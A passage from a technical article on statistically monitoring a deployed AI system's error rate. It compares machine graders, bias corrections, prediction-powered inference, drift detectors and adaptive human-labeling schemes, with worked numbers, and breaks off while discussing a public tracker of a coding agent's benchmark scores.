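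Grading every output by machine is cheap. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) reports prices of about 0.16 cents per grade for a strong model and 0.02 cents for a weaker one, so grading all 50,000 daily outputs in the running example would cost $78 or $10 a day. It would also remove nearly all the sampling noise. At a 2% error rate, the estimate from a day's 200 human labels has a standard deviation of about one percentage point, compared with less than a tenth of a point for the share of all outputs that a grader flags. If the error rate doubled for six hours, the human sample would contain only one extra error on average, but the grader would produce nearly 200 extra flags.

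### How an imperfect grader distorts the error rate

A grader makes two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity is the share of real errors that it flags, and its specificity is the share of correct outputs that it passes. If the true error rate is θ, the share of outputs the grader flags is

apparent rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ).

Suppose the grader has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%. On a normal day it flags 800 of the 1,000 real errors, but also 1,470 of the 49,000 correct outputs, so the apparent error rate is 4.5% and only 35% of the flagged outputs are real errors. The table shows how the apparent error rate changes when the system or the grader changes.

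| Situation | True error rate | Apparent error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2% | 4.5% |
| Errors double | 4% | 6.1% |
| Specificity falls from 97% to 95% | 2% | 6.5% |
| Errors double, but the grader can't tell the new ones from correct outputs | 4% | 4.5% |

If the grader stays the same, it would usually detect a doubling of the error rate within two hours of traffic. A day's grades provide about 124 nats of evidence for the rise, compared with 1.6 from the human labels. But a small fall in the grader's specificity, the share of correct outputs it marks as correct, looks like a larger rise than a real doubling because there are 49 correct outputs for every error. Collecting more grades doesn't help, since the false rise becomes just as statistically certain as a real one.

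The last row is more dangerous because nothing appears to have happened. Graders have known biases that could produce such blind spots. Kong and colleagues mention sensitivity to answer length and a bias toward the grading model's own text.

### Correcting for known mistakes

An operator who knows the grader's sensitivity and specificity can solve the equation above for the true rate:

estimated error rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

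Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to machine graders. An apparent rate of 6.08% gives (0.0608 − 0.03) / 0.77, or 4%, which is the true rate. But if the specificity has fallen to 95% without the operator noticing, the formula gives an estimate of 4.5% when the true rate is a healthy 2%.

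The operator has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from outputs that people have also labeled. If N is the number of machine grades, and people have found m₁ errors and m₀ correct outputs, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[ p(1 − p)/N + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ ] / (Se + Sp − 1)²,

where p is the apparent rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. With one day's 200 labels, typically four errors and 196 correct outputs, the standard deviation is 1.6 percentage points. Simply counting the errors in the same 200 labels gives 1.0, so the operator would do better to ignore the grader. Nearly 90% of the variance comes from not knowing the specificity precisely.

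Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected rate is more precise than human labels alone. If the error rate is 2% and the grader's sensitivity is 80%, its specificity must be above about 99%. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two AI answers, was accurate enough, though a small model was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how uncertain a high specificity estimate can be. Its classifier, which looked for similar pairs across reviewers, was right on 91 of 94 pairs that were not similar, a specificity of 96.8%. With so few cases, the 95% interval for its false positive rate runs from about 1% to 9%, far too wide to track an error rate of 2%. The correction can also give a negative rate when the apparent rate is below 3.2%, and the researchers then set it to zero.

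Labels from earlier days help if the grader is stable. After 30 days, the operator has 6,000 labels for estimating the grader's accuracy, and the standard deviation of each day's corrected rate falls to 0.3 points. Any remaining error in the estimated specificity shifts every day's rate by the same amount, so it barely affects comparisons between days. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the same calibration labels can be used for several models, provided that the grader makes the same mistakes on each. Reusing labels would suit a team that releases new models often, but the assumption is strong because a new model can make new kinds of errors.

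### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a method that doesn't assume anything about the grader. The operator takes the average machine grade over all outputs and adds the average difference between human and machine labels in a random sample:

estimated error rate = machine rate over all outputs + (human rate − machine rate) in the sample.

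Suppose the grader flags 6.1% of the day's outputs. In a sample of 200 that people also check, the grader flags 12 (6%) and the people find 8 errors (4%). Subtracting the difference of 2 percentage points from 6.1% gives an estimated error rate of 4.1%. If the grader's specificity falls, it flags more correct outputs in both the sample and the full stream, and on average the two increases cancel out in the estimate.

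This protection makes the estimate less precise when errors are rare. In the running example, people and the grader disagree on 3.3% of outputs, which is more than the error rate. The standard deviation of the estimate is 1.3 points, again larger than with human labels alone.

*PPI++* (2023) fixes this by letting the operator decide how much weight to give the grader:

estimated error rate = human rate in the sample + λ × (machine rate over all outputs − machine rate in the sample).

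Setting λ = 0 ignores the grader, and setting λ = 1 gives the original estimate. The best value here is about 0.35, which lowers the standard deviation to 0.85 points. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in large samples the tuned version is at least as precise as the original, which is at least as precise as the Rogan–Gladen correction, when all use the same labels. In their tests on Chatbot Arena data with human labels for 10% of the comparisons, the 90% intervals for a model's win rate were 27 to 30 points wide with tuning, 35 to 44 without it, and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen.

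Lee and colleagues point out that the Rogan–Gladen correction stays accurate when the error rate changes, as long as sensitivity and specificity don't, whereas the original prediction-powered estimate becomes biased if the human labels are old. If the operator measured the difference between human and machine labels at a 2% error rate and the rate then doubled, the prediction-powered estimate would be 3.5% instead of 4%. A monitor that uses prediction-powered inference therefore constantly needs fresh human labels.

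### How many human labels a grader saves

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turns the same idea into a formula for planning. The design is two-stage sampling, in which a machine grades every item and people then label a random part. Let n* be the number of human labels the operator would need without a grader, N the number of machine grades, and π the share of those outputs that also get a human label. The two designs are equally precise when

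1/n* = (1/N) × [ 1 + (1 − ρ²) × (1 − π)/π ].

Here ρ² is the squared correlation between the human labels and the values predicted from the machine grades, ranging from 0 for a useless grader to 1 for a perfect one. In Kim's example, n* = 200 and ρ² = 0.70, so 65 human labels are enough with 2,000 machine grades. With only 400 grades, 93 labels are needed, which still fits Kim's example budget of 100. The operator always needs at least n* × (1 − ρ²) human labels, or 60 in this example, no matter how many machine grades it collects.

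A ρ² of 0.70 is hard to reach when errors are rare. The table applies the formula to the running example, with 50,000 machine grades and a 2% error rate.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of flags that are real errors | ρ² | Human labels as precise as 200 without a grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 97% | 35% | 0.27 | 147 |
| 95% | 97% | 39% | 0.36 | 128 |
| 80% | 99% | 62% | 0.49 | 103 |
| 95% | 99% | 66% | 0.62 | 76 |
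| 80% | 99.9% | 94% | 0.75 | 50 |

Wrong flags on correct outputs limit the savings much more than missed errors do, so an operator who wants to improve a grader should reduce wrong flags first. With the grader in the first row, a fixed audit that has to tell 4% from 2% needs about 400 human labels instead of 580. This saves a useful day, but detection still takes far longer than the two hours that the machine grades alone seemed to offer, because the two-hour figure assumes that the grader never changes.

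Grader accuracy also varies with what is being judged. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and a model ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects of a conversation, where 1 is perfect agreement. In Kim's examples, assigning more human labels to the areas where the grader is weak reduces the total number of human labels needed. The reduction is up to about 13% when the grader is very good in one area and nearly useless in another, and about 2% when the differences are smaller.

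### Monitoring with machine labels

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* adds machine labels to the confidence limits of Podkopaev and Ramdas in a way that keeps the false-alarm guarantee regardless of the grader's quality. In its main language-model test, a small model answered questions from medical, general-knowledge and other benchmarks, and the monitor received one true label and 15 machine labels at each step. From step 200, the researchers added questions that a larger model had failed to answer. The average error rate since the start passed the allowed limit at step 280.

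The alarm came at about step 500 with machine labels and about step 530 without them. This cut the delay from 250 steps to 220 and saved 30 true labels, but required about 7,500 machine labels. With λ adjusted during monitoring, better graders led to earlier alarms, from step 509 on average with the weakest grader to step 450 with the strongest. When there was no harmful change, the share of runs with a false alarm stayed below its target of 0.15 throughout.

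Machine labels can also make detection slower. A corrected estimate for a single output can be below 0 or above 1, so the confidence limits have to allow for a wider range. The alarm comes sooner only if the grader reduces noise enough to offset this. As in the calculations above, a grader is a modest supplement to human labels when the false-alarm guarantee is sound.

### A good average can hide large differences

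*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) tested an automatic grader on six models' answers to questions about films, cities and scientists that don't exist. The grader had to flag answers that made claims about these subjects as if they were real. The questions were asked under six conditions. In one, the model answered without any follow-up, and in others, a follow-up message asked it to reconsider or insisted that the subject existed.

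In a balanced audit of 288 answers, the grader had an F1 score of 0.916 out of a maximum of 1. (F1 combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flags that are right.) But the share of acceptable answers that it wrongly flagged ranged from 0.026 in one condition to 0.333 in another. Each condition had only 48 answers, and the differences could be due to chance (p = 0.105). The reference labels also came from another AI model, so the study measures disagreement between machines. It illustrates how a pooled score could hide differences between conditions, but it is weaker evidence about how much graders really vary.

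If real graders vary as much as this, a change in traffic alone could set off an alarm. Suppose 5% of the requests in the running example moved from a type with a false-positive rate of 0.026 to one with 0.333. The apparent error rate would rise by about 1.5 percentage points, as much as if the true rate had doubled. *PromptOps* (2026) calls this kind of problem judge drift and notes that a grader can stop agreeing with people because the traffic has changed, even if the grader has not.

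Crayton also found that precision depended heavily on how the audit sample was drawn. Precision on answers given after a neutral request to reconsider was 67% in an audit with extra difficult cases and 96% in the balanced one. Part of such a gap can come from how common errors are in each sample. In the running example, 35% of the grader's flags are right, but the same grader would have a precision of 96% on a test set where half the outputs are errors. An operator should therefore be suspicious of a vendor's precision figure and measure the grader on a random sample of live traffic. Netflix keeps its test set close to half failures to have enough failures to study, and Kong and colleagues warn that scores on it do not show how often live explanations fail.

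Correcting each condition separately would solve the problem in principle, but it requires many labels. Crayton applied the Rogan–Gladen formula to two conditions with 48 labels each. The corrected difference between them was 3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −15 to +20.

### Mistakes by human reviewers

The corrections above bring the machine grades into line with the human labels, including the labels' mistakes. Lee and colleagues assume that reviewers have settled their disagreements, and they treat the resulting labels as the truth. But human reviewers also have imperfect sensitivity and specificity. If they catch every error but also mark 1% of correct outputs as wrong, a true error rate of 2% looks like about 3%. Adding a reviewer who is a little too strict could therefore be mistaken for the start of a real rise in errors.

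At Netflix, at least three people rate each sampled explanation, and the majority decides. If each reviewer independently marked 1% of correct outputs as errors, a majority of three would do so only 0.03% of the time. In practice the improvement is smaller, because reviewers tend to misjudge the same ambiguous cases. Using three reviewers for everything would also reduce the running example's daily sample from 200 outputs to 66. Having a second person check only the outputs that the first marks as errors, usually four to six a day, takes less work and removes most of the wrong marks. To find out how many errors reviewers miss, the operator can mix some known errors into their work. Reviewers also shouldn't see the machine's verdict before giving their own, as Crayton recommends.

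Netflix uses the disagreement between reviewers to decide how good the grader has to be. Each week the company compares the grader and every reviewer with the majority label, and investigates if the grader scores more than two standard deviations below the average reviewer. The limit loosens in difficult weeks, when people disagree more, but it also loosens when reviewers are careless. The grader stayed within the limit throughout a five-week test, so the data can't show whether the rule would catch a grader that had become worse.

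### When the grader's own model changes

Many operators rent their grader from an AI company, which may update it without notice. Li uses an anchor set, a fixed collection of human-labeled outputs that the current grader regularly rescores. The monitored system can't affect these old outputs, so if the gap between human and machine scores changes, the grader must have changed. Li tests the gap with an e-process after every new score.

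In simulations with a real update, the new grader gave scores up to 0.07 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. With 50 anchors, and one scored again after every 20 new items, the monitor detected the update in 7% of runs. With 200 anchors, and one scored again after every 5 new items, it detected the update in all 60 runs on one dataset and in 83% of runs on another. Repeating an ordinary significance test on recent scores, a common alternative, gave false alarms in 75% of runs on the first dataset when nothing had changed.

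Too few anchors can cause a false alarm about the system, which can be worse than a late alarm. When Li made the grader much stricter, the monitor with 50 anchors falsely attributed the falling scores to the system in 48 of 60 runs, because the main alarm went off before the anchors showed that the grader had changed. With 200 anchors, this never happened on the same dataset.

### The smallest human sample that keeps a grader trustworthy

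An operator needs anchors to detect changes in the grader and fresh labels to detect changes in the traffic. Anchors alone can't show that the grader performs poorly on new kinds of requests.

The anchors need little extra work, because the 3,000 outputs labeled to measure the baseline already include about 60 errors and 2,940 correct outputs. By the auditor's formula for clean samples, finding no new false flags among 149 correct anchors rules out a rise of two percentage points in the false-positive rate, and finding none among 299 rules out a rise of one point. Real updates usually change some verdicts in both directions, so a larger set is safer. Rescoring all 3,000 would cost less than five dollars at Li's higher price, and the operator can do it immediately after any announced update.

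Sampling flagged and passed outputs separately is an efficient way to collect fresh labels, and Netflix does this with its weekly sample of about 300. If the apparent error rate jumps, reviewers should check the flagged outputs first. About half of the flags (53%) are real errors if the true error rate has doubled, but only 25% are if the grader's specificity has fallen to 95%. Reviewers can therefore check 30 flagged outputs and treat the rise as real if at least 12 are errors. This rule gives the right answer about 94% of the time in either case.

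Errors that the grader misses appear only among the outputs it passes. Normally 0.4% of passed outputs are wrong. If the error rate doubles and the grader passes the new errors as often as it passes correct outputs, the share that is wrong rises to 2.5%. Checking a sample of 280 passed outputs, and raising an alarm if at least four are wrong, detects this increase 91% of the time and gives a false alarm 3% of the time.

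The minimum for the running example is therefore about 310 fresh labels per check, plus the anchors. At 200 reviews a day, the operator can run a check about every day and a half. Checking only once a week would save most of the reviewers' time, but an undetected doubling of the error rate could continue for a week or more, adding 1,000 wrong answers a day.

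## The adaptive answer: let cheap signals decide when to buy labels

A reviewer who checks the same number of outputs every day spends most of that effort on days when nothing is wrong. The adaptive approach labels few outputs in normal times and more when something looks suspicious. A common warning sign is an input shift, a change in the requests the system receives. Comparing requests requires no labels, so a monitor can compare all of today's 50,000 with last month's.

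Some people claim that an input shift justifies an alarm by itself, which would make labels unnecessary. Others claim that it justifies only more labeling, and that any alarm should be based on those labels.

### Many input shifts do no harm

Cao trained a model on Californian census records to predict people's income level. Its error rate in California was 17.1%. Records from Washington, DC, and South Dakota differed from California's by similar amounts, but the error rate fell to 14.9% in DC and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) reports a similar contrast for a model that interprets tissue images. Images from two new sites looked very different from the familiar ones, but the model became much less accurate at only one of the sites.

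*Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) measured how often such cases mislead a detector. An input-shift detector flagged 43% of time windows in one condition where the model still worked well, but only 13% in another where it had become much worse. Across all conditions, it flagged 38% of the harmful windows and 31% of the harmless ones. Averaging over five windows raised the share of harmless windows flagged to 53%, because more data made real but harmless input changes easier to detect.

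An operator with a large stream has the same problem. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. With 50,000 requests on each of two days, it would usually flag a change from 40% to 41% in the share of requests under 100 words, which hardly any operator would want an alarm for.

### The best case for alarms without labels

A better label-free method looks for signs that the model performs poorly on the new inputs. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduces one called D3M, which measures how much slightly different versions of the same model disagree. The versions fit the training data about equally well, so they should mostly agree on familiar inputs. If they disagree much more on new inputs, the training data probably did not determine the answers, and the model's outputs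 may be little more than guesses.

To use the method, the operator first trains a classifier whose last layer describes a range of plausible models instead of a single one. The operator then calibrates it on familiar inputs by repeatedly drawing a batch, sampling many versions of the model, and recording the highest rate at which any version disagrees with the main model. Finally, the operator calculates the same figure for each batch of live inputs and raises an alarm if it is above, say, 90% of the calibration figures.

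Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three kinds of data where the model was known to get worse. The table shows how often D3M raised an alarm when they allowed false alarms in at most 10% of batches.

| Data | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-disease records from other hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| A newer set of everyday photographs | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Tissue images from another hospital | 89% | 93% | 99% |

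These results are impressive for so few inputs and no labels, although the heart-disease results varied widely between runs. D3M also raised few false alarms on hospital records, where a model that predicted death within 14 days kept nearly all its accuracy for years after 2018. When Nguyen and colleagues trained the model on adults aged 18 to 52 and tested it on older patients, its performance dropped and D3M detected the change.

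However, if an operator checks daily, a 10% chance of a false alarm per batch means one false alarm every ten days on average. A limit strict enough to cut that to one a year would lower the detection rates in the table.

The method's guarantees also require that the correct answer to each input stays the same. Suppose a company shortens its refund period from 60 days to 30. Customers ask the same questions and the system gives the same answers, but some of those answers are now wrong. All the versions of the model still agree, so D3M does not detect the new errors.

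D3M can fail even when the correct answers haven't changed. If the main model is poorly trained, its versions may already disagree as much on familiar inputs as they do on new ones. Nguyen and colleagues prove that D3M then detects harmful shifts only about as often as it gives false alarms, however many inputs it processes.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) estimates the effect of a shift by reproducing it in older, labelled data. This first requires finding out whether the people behind the data have changed or a pipeline fault has garbled the inputs, because either can cause the same shift. In tests with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally improved the estimates. The method works only if the old labels are still correct, so it would also miss the new refund policy.

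Label-free alarms are therefore most useful where labels arrive too late to help, as with patient outcomes. An operator who can get a few hundred labels within a day or two can use them to find out more reliably whether a shift is harmful.

### False alarms when nothing has changed

Shift detectors can also raise alarms when the inputs have not changed. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) ran five common detectors once a day for 30 simulated days. Every daily batch came from the same dataset of adults' incomes as the reference data, so every alarm was false. Singh tried batches of 50 to 500 records and repeated each test with five random seeds.

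The population stability index, which banks use in credit scoring, gave the worst results. It sorts a feature such as age into ten bins and compares each bin's share in the new batch with its share in the reference data:

index = sum over bins of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share).

By convention, an index above 0.2 counts as a shift.

| Records per daily batch | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 | 300 or more |
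|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days with a false alarm, out of 30 | 30 | 29 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

The limit of 0.2 does not account for sampling noise. With ten bins and a batch of n records, noise alone produces an average index of about 9/n, which is 0.18 for 50 records and 0.045 for 200. This is a problem for a monitor that calculates a separate index for each small customer, but not for one that reads all 50,000 requests together.

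The three statistical tests in the study gave false alarms on less than one day in 30 at every batch size. One of them gave few false alarms because it was insensitive, and it never detected a change in people's ages, even a shift of 20 years. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised alarms on 90% of the days after a 20-year shift began and on 30% of the days after a five-year shift.

Singh also concludes that a Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted chance of a false alarm among all the features, reduces false alarms but makes the tests less sensitive. The experiment shows neither effect, because the false-alarm counts are the same with and without the correction and Singh gives no detection rates for the corrected tests. A 5% test on a single feature should give an average of 1.5 false alarms in 30 days. Even the uncorrected tests gave fewer than that, so they may have been stricter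 than Singh intended.

Operators still have to balance false alarms against missed shifts. If an operator tests 14 independent features at the 5% level each day, at least one gives a false alarm on 51% of days. Dividing the 5% threshold by 14 for each test keeps the daily chance of any false alarm below 5%. But if a shift affects one feature and the original test would have detected it 80% of the time, the corrected test detects it only about 45% of the time.

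### Letting the score set the pace

The operator can also use the labels themselves to decide when to label more. *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings* (Banerjee and Veeravalli, 2012) applies this idea in DE-CuSum, a data-efficient version of the CUSUM.

While the score is at zero or above, the operator labels every output and updates the score as in a CUSUM. When the score falls below zero, labeling stops. The score then rises by a small fixed amount, μ, with each unlabeled output, and labeling resumes when it gets back to zero. The further the score fell, the longer the pause. On a healthy system, the share of outputs that get a label is approximately

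μ / (μ + D),

where D is the average amount by which a label lowers the score. In the running example, D is 0.0063 nats, so the operator gets the usual label rate of 0.4% by setting μ to about 0.000025.

With this setting, a reviewer checks one output, and if it is correct, the next roughly 810 go unchecked. If it is wrong, the score jumps to 0.69 and the reviewer keeps checking until the score falls below zero, which takes 34 more outputs if all are correct. The operator still uses 200 labels a day on average, but many come in bursts after an error.

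With the CUSUM's threshold of 4.9, DE-CuSum gives a false alarm every 134 days, the same rate as the CUSUM with 200 random labels a day. After the error rate doubles, both need about 530 labels to raise an alarm. The CUSUM takes 2.6 days to collect them, while DE-CuSum takes 19 hours, or about 39,000 outputs, because it labels continuously once errors become frequent. This reduces the extra wrong answers from about 2,600 to 800.

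The gain depends on having reviewers available at short notice. In the final burst, they would have to label several hundred outputs that the system produces in about ten minutes. If they can label at most 200 a day, collecting 530 labels takes 2.6 days under any rule. Labeling consecutive outputs also resembles the block selection that auditors avoid. Neighboring outputs may share a cause of error, but the calculation assumes that they don't.

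Banerjee and Veeravalli proved that DE-CuSum's detection delay stays within a constant of the ordinary CUSUM's, however rare the operator wants false alarms to be. Compared with a CUSUM that used all the data, DE-CuSum was slightly slower in their simulations when it observed half of the data and about six observations slower when it observed a quarter. At the 50% rate, it was considerably faster than a CUSUM whose observations were chosen by coin toss.

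### The cost of waiting for the next label

Between labels, a rule like DE-CuSum learns nothing. Cao asked how much this costs, and whether watching the inputs can avoid it. The answer depends on three quantities:

- b is the label rate while the system is healthy. It doesn't limit labeling after a change.
- A sets how rare false alarms must be. For every system within the tolerable error rate, the chance of a false alarm in the first m outputs must be at most m/A.
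- h is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new error rate and the tolerable one, which is the average evidence that one label provides.

Cao proved that any rule that decides when to label from its own past labels has a worst-case delay of at least

ln A / h + 1/b

outputs, apart from smaller terms. The first part is the time it takes to collect evidence when every output gets a label. The second is the wait for the next label.

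If reviewers check every 100th output and the error rate rises just after a check, 99 outputs pass before anyone can notice. An adaptive rule can shorten some gaps between checks, but its budget on a healthy system keeps the average gap at about 1/b, so some gaps are at least that long. Lorden's criterion measures the delay from the worst starting moment, so the whole gap counts. With evenly spaced labels, the average wait after a rise at a random moment would be only half as long.

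Cao compares the degraded system with an imaginary one that receives the same new inputs but has exactly the tolerable error rate. An alarm on the imaginary system would be false, so the rule must tell the two apart. Under the limit on false alarms, this requires about ln A nats of evidence, and each output provides at most h nats on average, even if it is labeled.

Cao must still show that the waiting time and the evidence needed add up, because a rule might have long waits in some cases and need a lot of evidence only in others. Cao rules this out by averaging both quantities over the same set of starting moments. The proof also needs the limit on false alarms within a fixed window, since a limit on the average run length alone is too weak.

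An input trigger can remove the wait. Cao's version divides the stream into blocks and compares the average input in each block with the baseline. If a block looks unusual, reviewers label every output in the next one. Only labels can raise an alarm, so a harmless shift in the inputs adds review work but doesn't weaken the false-alarm guarantee. The decision to label a block comes before its outputs appear, so the labeled outputs still represent the stream.

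When the harmful change also shifts the inputs, the trigger reduces the worst-case delay to about ln A / h. Cao proved this for a simple model in which the inputs follow a normal distribution whose average jumps. When the inputs don't change, watching them doesn't help, and no rule can detect the harmful change before its next label.

### Input triggers on census data

Cao tested these predictions with the income model, using a tolerable error rate of 20.1%. In one test, the data switched from California to South Dakota. In another, the inputs still came from California, but Cao reversed 15% of the verdicts at random, which raised the error rate to 27%. The table gives the average delay over 500 runs, measured in outputs. Runs without an alarm count as 200,000 outputs, so averages that include many of them understate the true delay.

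| Label rate before the change | South Dakota: random labels | South Dakota: label-history rule | South Dakota: input trigger | Unchanged inputs: label-history rule | Unchanged inputs: input trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82,900 | 4,260 | 1,160 | 4,910 | 136,000 (31% missed) |
| 0.5% | 156,000 (30% missed) | 6,800 | 1,230 | 8,420 | 171,000 (63% missed) |
| 0.2% | 196,000 (92% missed) | 16,700 | 1,290 | 19,000 | 194,000 (92% missed) |

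The South Dakota results match the theory. As labels became scarcer, the delay grew roughly in proportion under the label-history rule, which resembles DE-CuSum, but hardly changed under the input trigger. At a label rate of 1%, however, most of the improvement came from increasing the labeling at all, which both rules do. The label-history rule cut the delay to about a twentieth of what it was with random labels, and the input trigger cut it by a further factor of almost four.

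Random labeling at 1% used about 830 labels to detect the change, and labeling every output used 878. Each label was thus about equally informative, and the delays differed because labels arrived faster when every output was labeled.

The last column shows the input trigger's main weakness. When the inputs did not change, it rarely started labeling, and at the lowest label rate it missed the rise in 92% of runs. Cao's remedy is to run both rules at once, each with half of the labels. At a total label rate of 0.5%, in South Dakota the combination was only about 2% slower than the trigger alone. With unchanged inputs, it missed no rises but took 16,200 outputs to detect them, nearly twice as many as the label-history rule.

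The other weakness is that harmless shifts also lead to heavy labeling. In DC, where the model made fewer errors than in California, the input trigger sent about 99.8% of all later outputs for labeling. The same thing happened in Alaska with a second model, which predicted commuting times. None of the rules gave a false alarm there, but the trigger kept sending nearly every output for labeling. The limit on labeling applies only while the inputs look normal, so it no longer applies after a lasting shift.

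Cao reduced this extra labeling in DC with a reset. The monitor uses the extra labels to test whether the error rate is below the tolerable level. Once the evidence for this is strong enough, the monitor adopts the new inputs as its baseline and labeling returns to normal. The reset reduced labeling to about 2% of outputs over the whole period and to below the original rate by the end. It did not affect detection of the harmful shifts.

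### Surging labels in the running example

At a label rate of 0.4%, the wait of 1/b is 250 outputs, which the system produces in about seven minutes, with five extra wrong answers. Collecting the evidence takes ln A / h outputs, or about 1,970 for a tolerable rate of 2%, a rise to 4% and an A equal to 125 days of outputs. The system produces these in an hour, but reviewers who label 200 a day would need almost ten days to check them all.

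That formula overstates the labels needed, as it did for the CUSUM. The e-detector needs about 610 labels to detect the same rise, which takes three days at 200 a day and about seven hours at 2,000 a day. Removing the seven-minute wait would make no practical difference, so at this volume nearly all the gain comes from surging, or labeling much faster once there is reason for suspicion. The wait would be as long as the evidence term only if reviewers checked about 25 outputs a day.

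There is an exception if reviewers work only during the day. If the error rate doubles just after they leave and they return 15 hours later, the system will have given about 600 extra wrong answers before anyone reads one. An input trigger that calls in a reviewer overnight can prevent many of these, but only if the inputs have changed.

Surges in labeling also need a limit. If the trigger behaved as it did in DC, it would require almost 50,000 labels a day. The operator can instead start one of Wald's sequential tests each time the trigger goes off. With a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing a doubling of the error rate, the test takes about 315 labels on average when the system is healthy. If the test finds no doubling, the operator accepts the new inputs as normal. One harmless shift a month would use about 5% of the month's 6,000 labels, but daily triggers would use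 more than the reviewers can provide.

The operator needs other triggers besides input shifts, because some of the most likely causes of a sudden rise in errors leave the inputs unchanged. A software update, for example, can change the system's answers while customers keep asking the same questions. The operator knows when updates happen and can label more outputs after each one. A machine grader is also a useful trigger because it checks the outputs themselves and may detect errors that don't show up in the inputs. The operator still needs a steady random sample to detect rises that none of these signals reveal. If reviewers set aside half of their 200 daily labels for it, a CUSUM on that sample alone would detect a doubling of the error rate in a little over five days, with a false alarm about every 270 days.

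## First dispute: does the promised false-alarm rate hold in practice?

The false-alarm figures given so far assume that the operator knows the baseline error rate, that labels are independent, and that the traffic stays much the same. Users of control charts and CUSUMs consider these assumptions good enough for planning. Developers of e-processes object that real streams violate them, and offer guarantees that need fewer assumptions. The objection holds in the running example, where ordinary violations make false alarms five to seven times as frequent as promised, but one of those violations also breaks the e-process guarantee.

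### Three ways to count false alarms

Part of the disagreement is about what to count. An operator can state the chance of a false alarm per test, the average run length, or the chance of at least one false alarm within a stated period. If each test has an independent chance α of a false alarm, the chance of at least one within m tests is 1 − (1 − α)^m. For the daily chart with 200 labels, the three measures compare as follows:

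| Alarm at | Chance per day | Average run length | Chance within 30 days | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 errors | 0.75% | 134 days | 20% | 94% |
| 11 errors | 0.25% | 395 days | 7% | 60% |
| 12 errors | 0.08% | 1,270 days | 2% | 25% |

With an average of one false alarm every 395 days, an operator has only a 40% chance of a first year without one. To keep the chance of a false alarm within a year to 10%, the average run length must be about nine and a half years.

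The same conversion can test whether a promised false-alarm rate holds in practice. *A Method for Detecting Life-Threatening Signals in Serum Potassium Level* (2016) applied a detector with an average run length of about 180 measurements to blood tests from heart-attack patients. That run length implies a 28% chance of a false alarm within 60 measurements, but the detector raised an alarm for 39% of the survivors in that time. With a stricter threshold, the implied chance was 5% and the detector raised an alarm for 23% of survivors. The researchers concluded that survivors' potassium levels also change, but by smaller amounts. An underestimate of normal variation would produce the same excess of alarms, and the number of alarms doesn't distinguish the two explanations.

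The average number of checks until a false alarm is also hard to interpret when monitoring has a fixed end, for instance because a new model replaces the current one after 30 days. For this case, *Monitoring the Ratio of two Normal Variables using EWMA Type Control Charts* (2026) uses a truncated average, which counts a run of 30 checks without an alarm as 31. It recommends setting this average equal to the number of checks and describes the result as roughly one signal per run. But if the checks are independent, a truncated average of 30 means that only about 6% of healthy runs contain a false alarm.

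Cao constructed an extreme example of how an average run length can mislead. Before it starts, a monitor makes one random choice. With a probability of 99%, it raises an alarm at the first output. Otherwise it labels every output and uses a detector with an average run length of 2.5 million outputs. The overall average is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 2,500,000 ≈ 25,000 outputs,

which sounds respectable for a monitor that nearly always gives a false alarm immediately. It even meets a label budget of 1% on average. Its detection delay looks excellent as well, because any monitor still running after the first output is one that labels everything.

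Real monitors often have a milder form of this problem. If luck decides whether a team gets a chart with many false alarms or one with hardly any, the quiet charts can raise the average time to a false alarm enough to hide the noisy ones. Cao's limit on false alarms within every period, described earlier, guards against this. E-detectors meet that limit. With an alarm threshold of 25,000, the chance of a false alarm in the first 30 days, or 6,000 labels, is at most 24%.

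*Discussion on "Is average run length to false alarm always an informative criterion?"* (2008) argued for limiting the probability of a false alarm within a given period, and tested such limits on data with an unknown baseline. For an operator, this is the better way to state the promised rate, because a team can check "a 20% chance of a false alarm this month" against its own experience.

### A public tracker and its disputed alarm

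MarginLab, a company that says it has no ties to AI developers, publishes a daily test of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The test uses 50 software problems from SWE-Bench-Pro, and the tracker shows the share solved over the past day, week and month. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, the company built the tracker after Anthropic reported in September 2025 that faults had degraded Claude's answers.

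The tracker treats each task as an independent coin toss and reports any change that is significant at the 5% level. With 50 tasks and a baseline of 58%, a daily result must differ from the baseline by about 14 percentage points to be reported. In late January 2026, the monthly figure was 54% over 655 runs, and the tracker reported the fall as significant. Programmers argued about it on the forum Hacker News, in a thread mirrored by frontpage.

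If 58% is the exact baseline, the monthly figure has a standard deviation of

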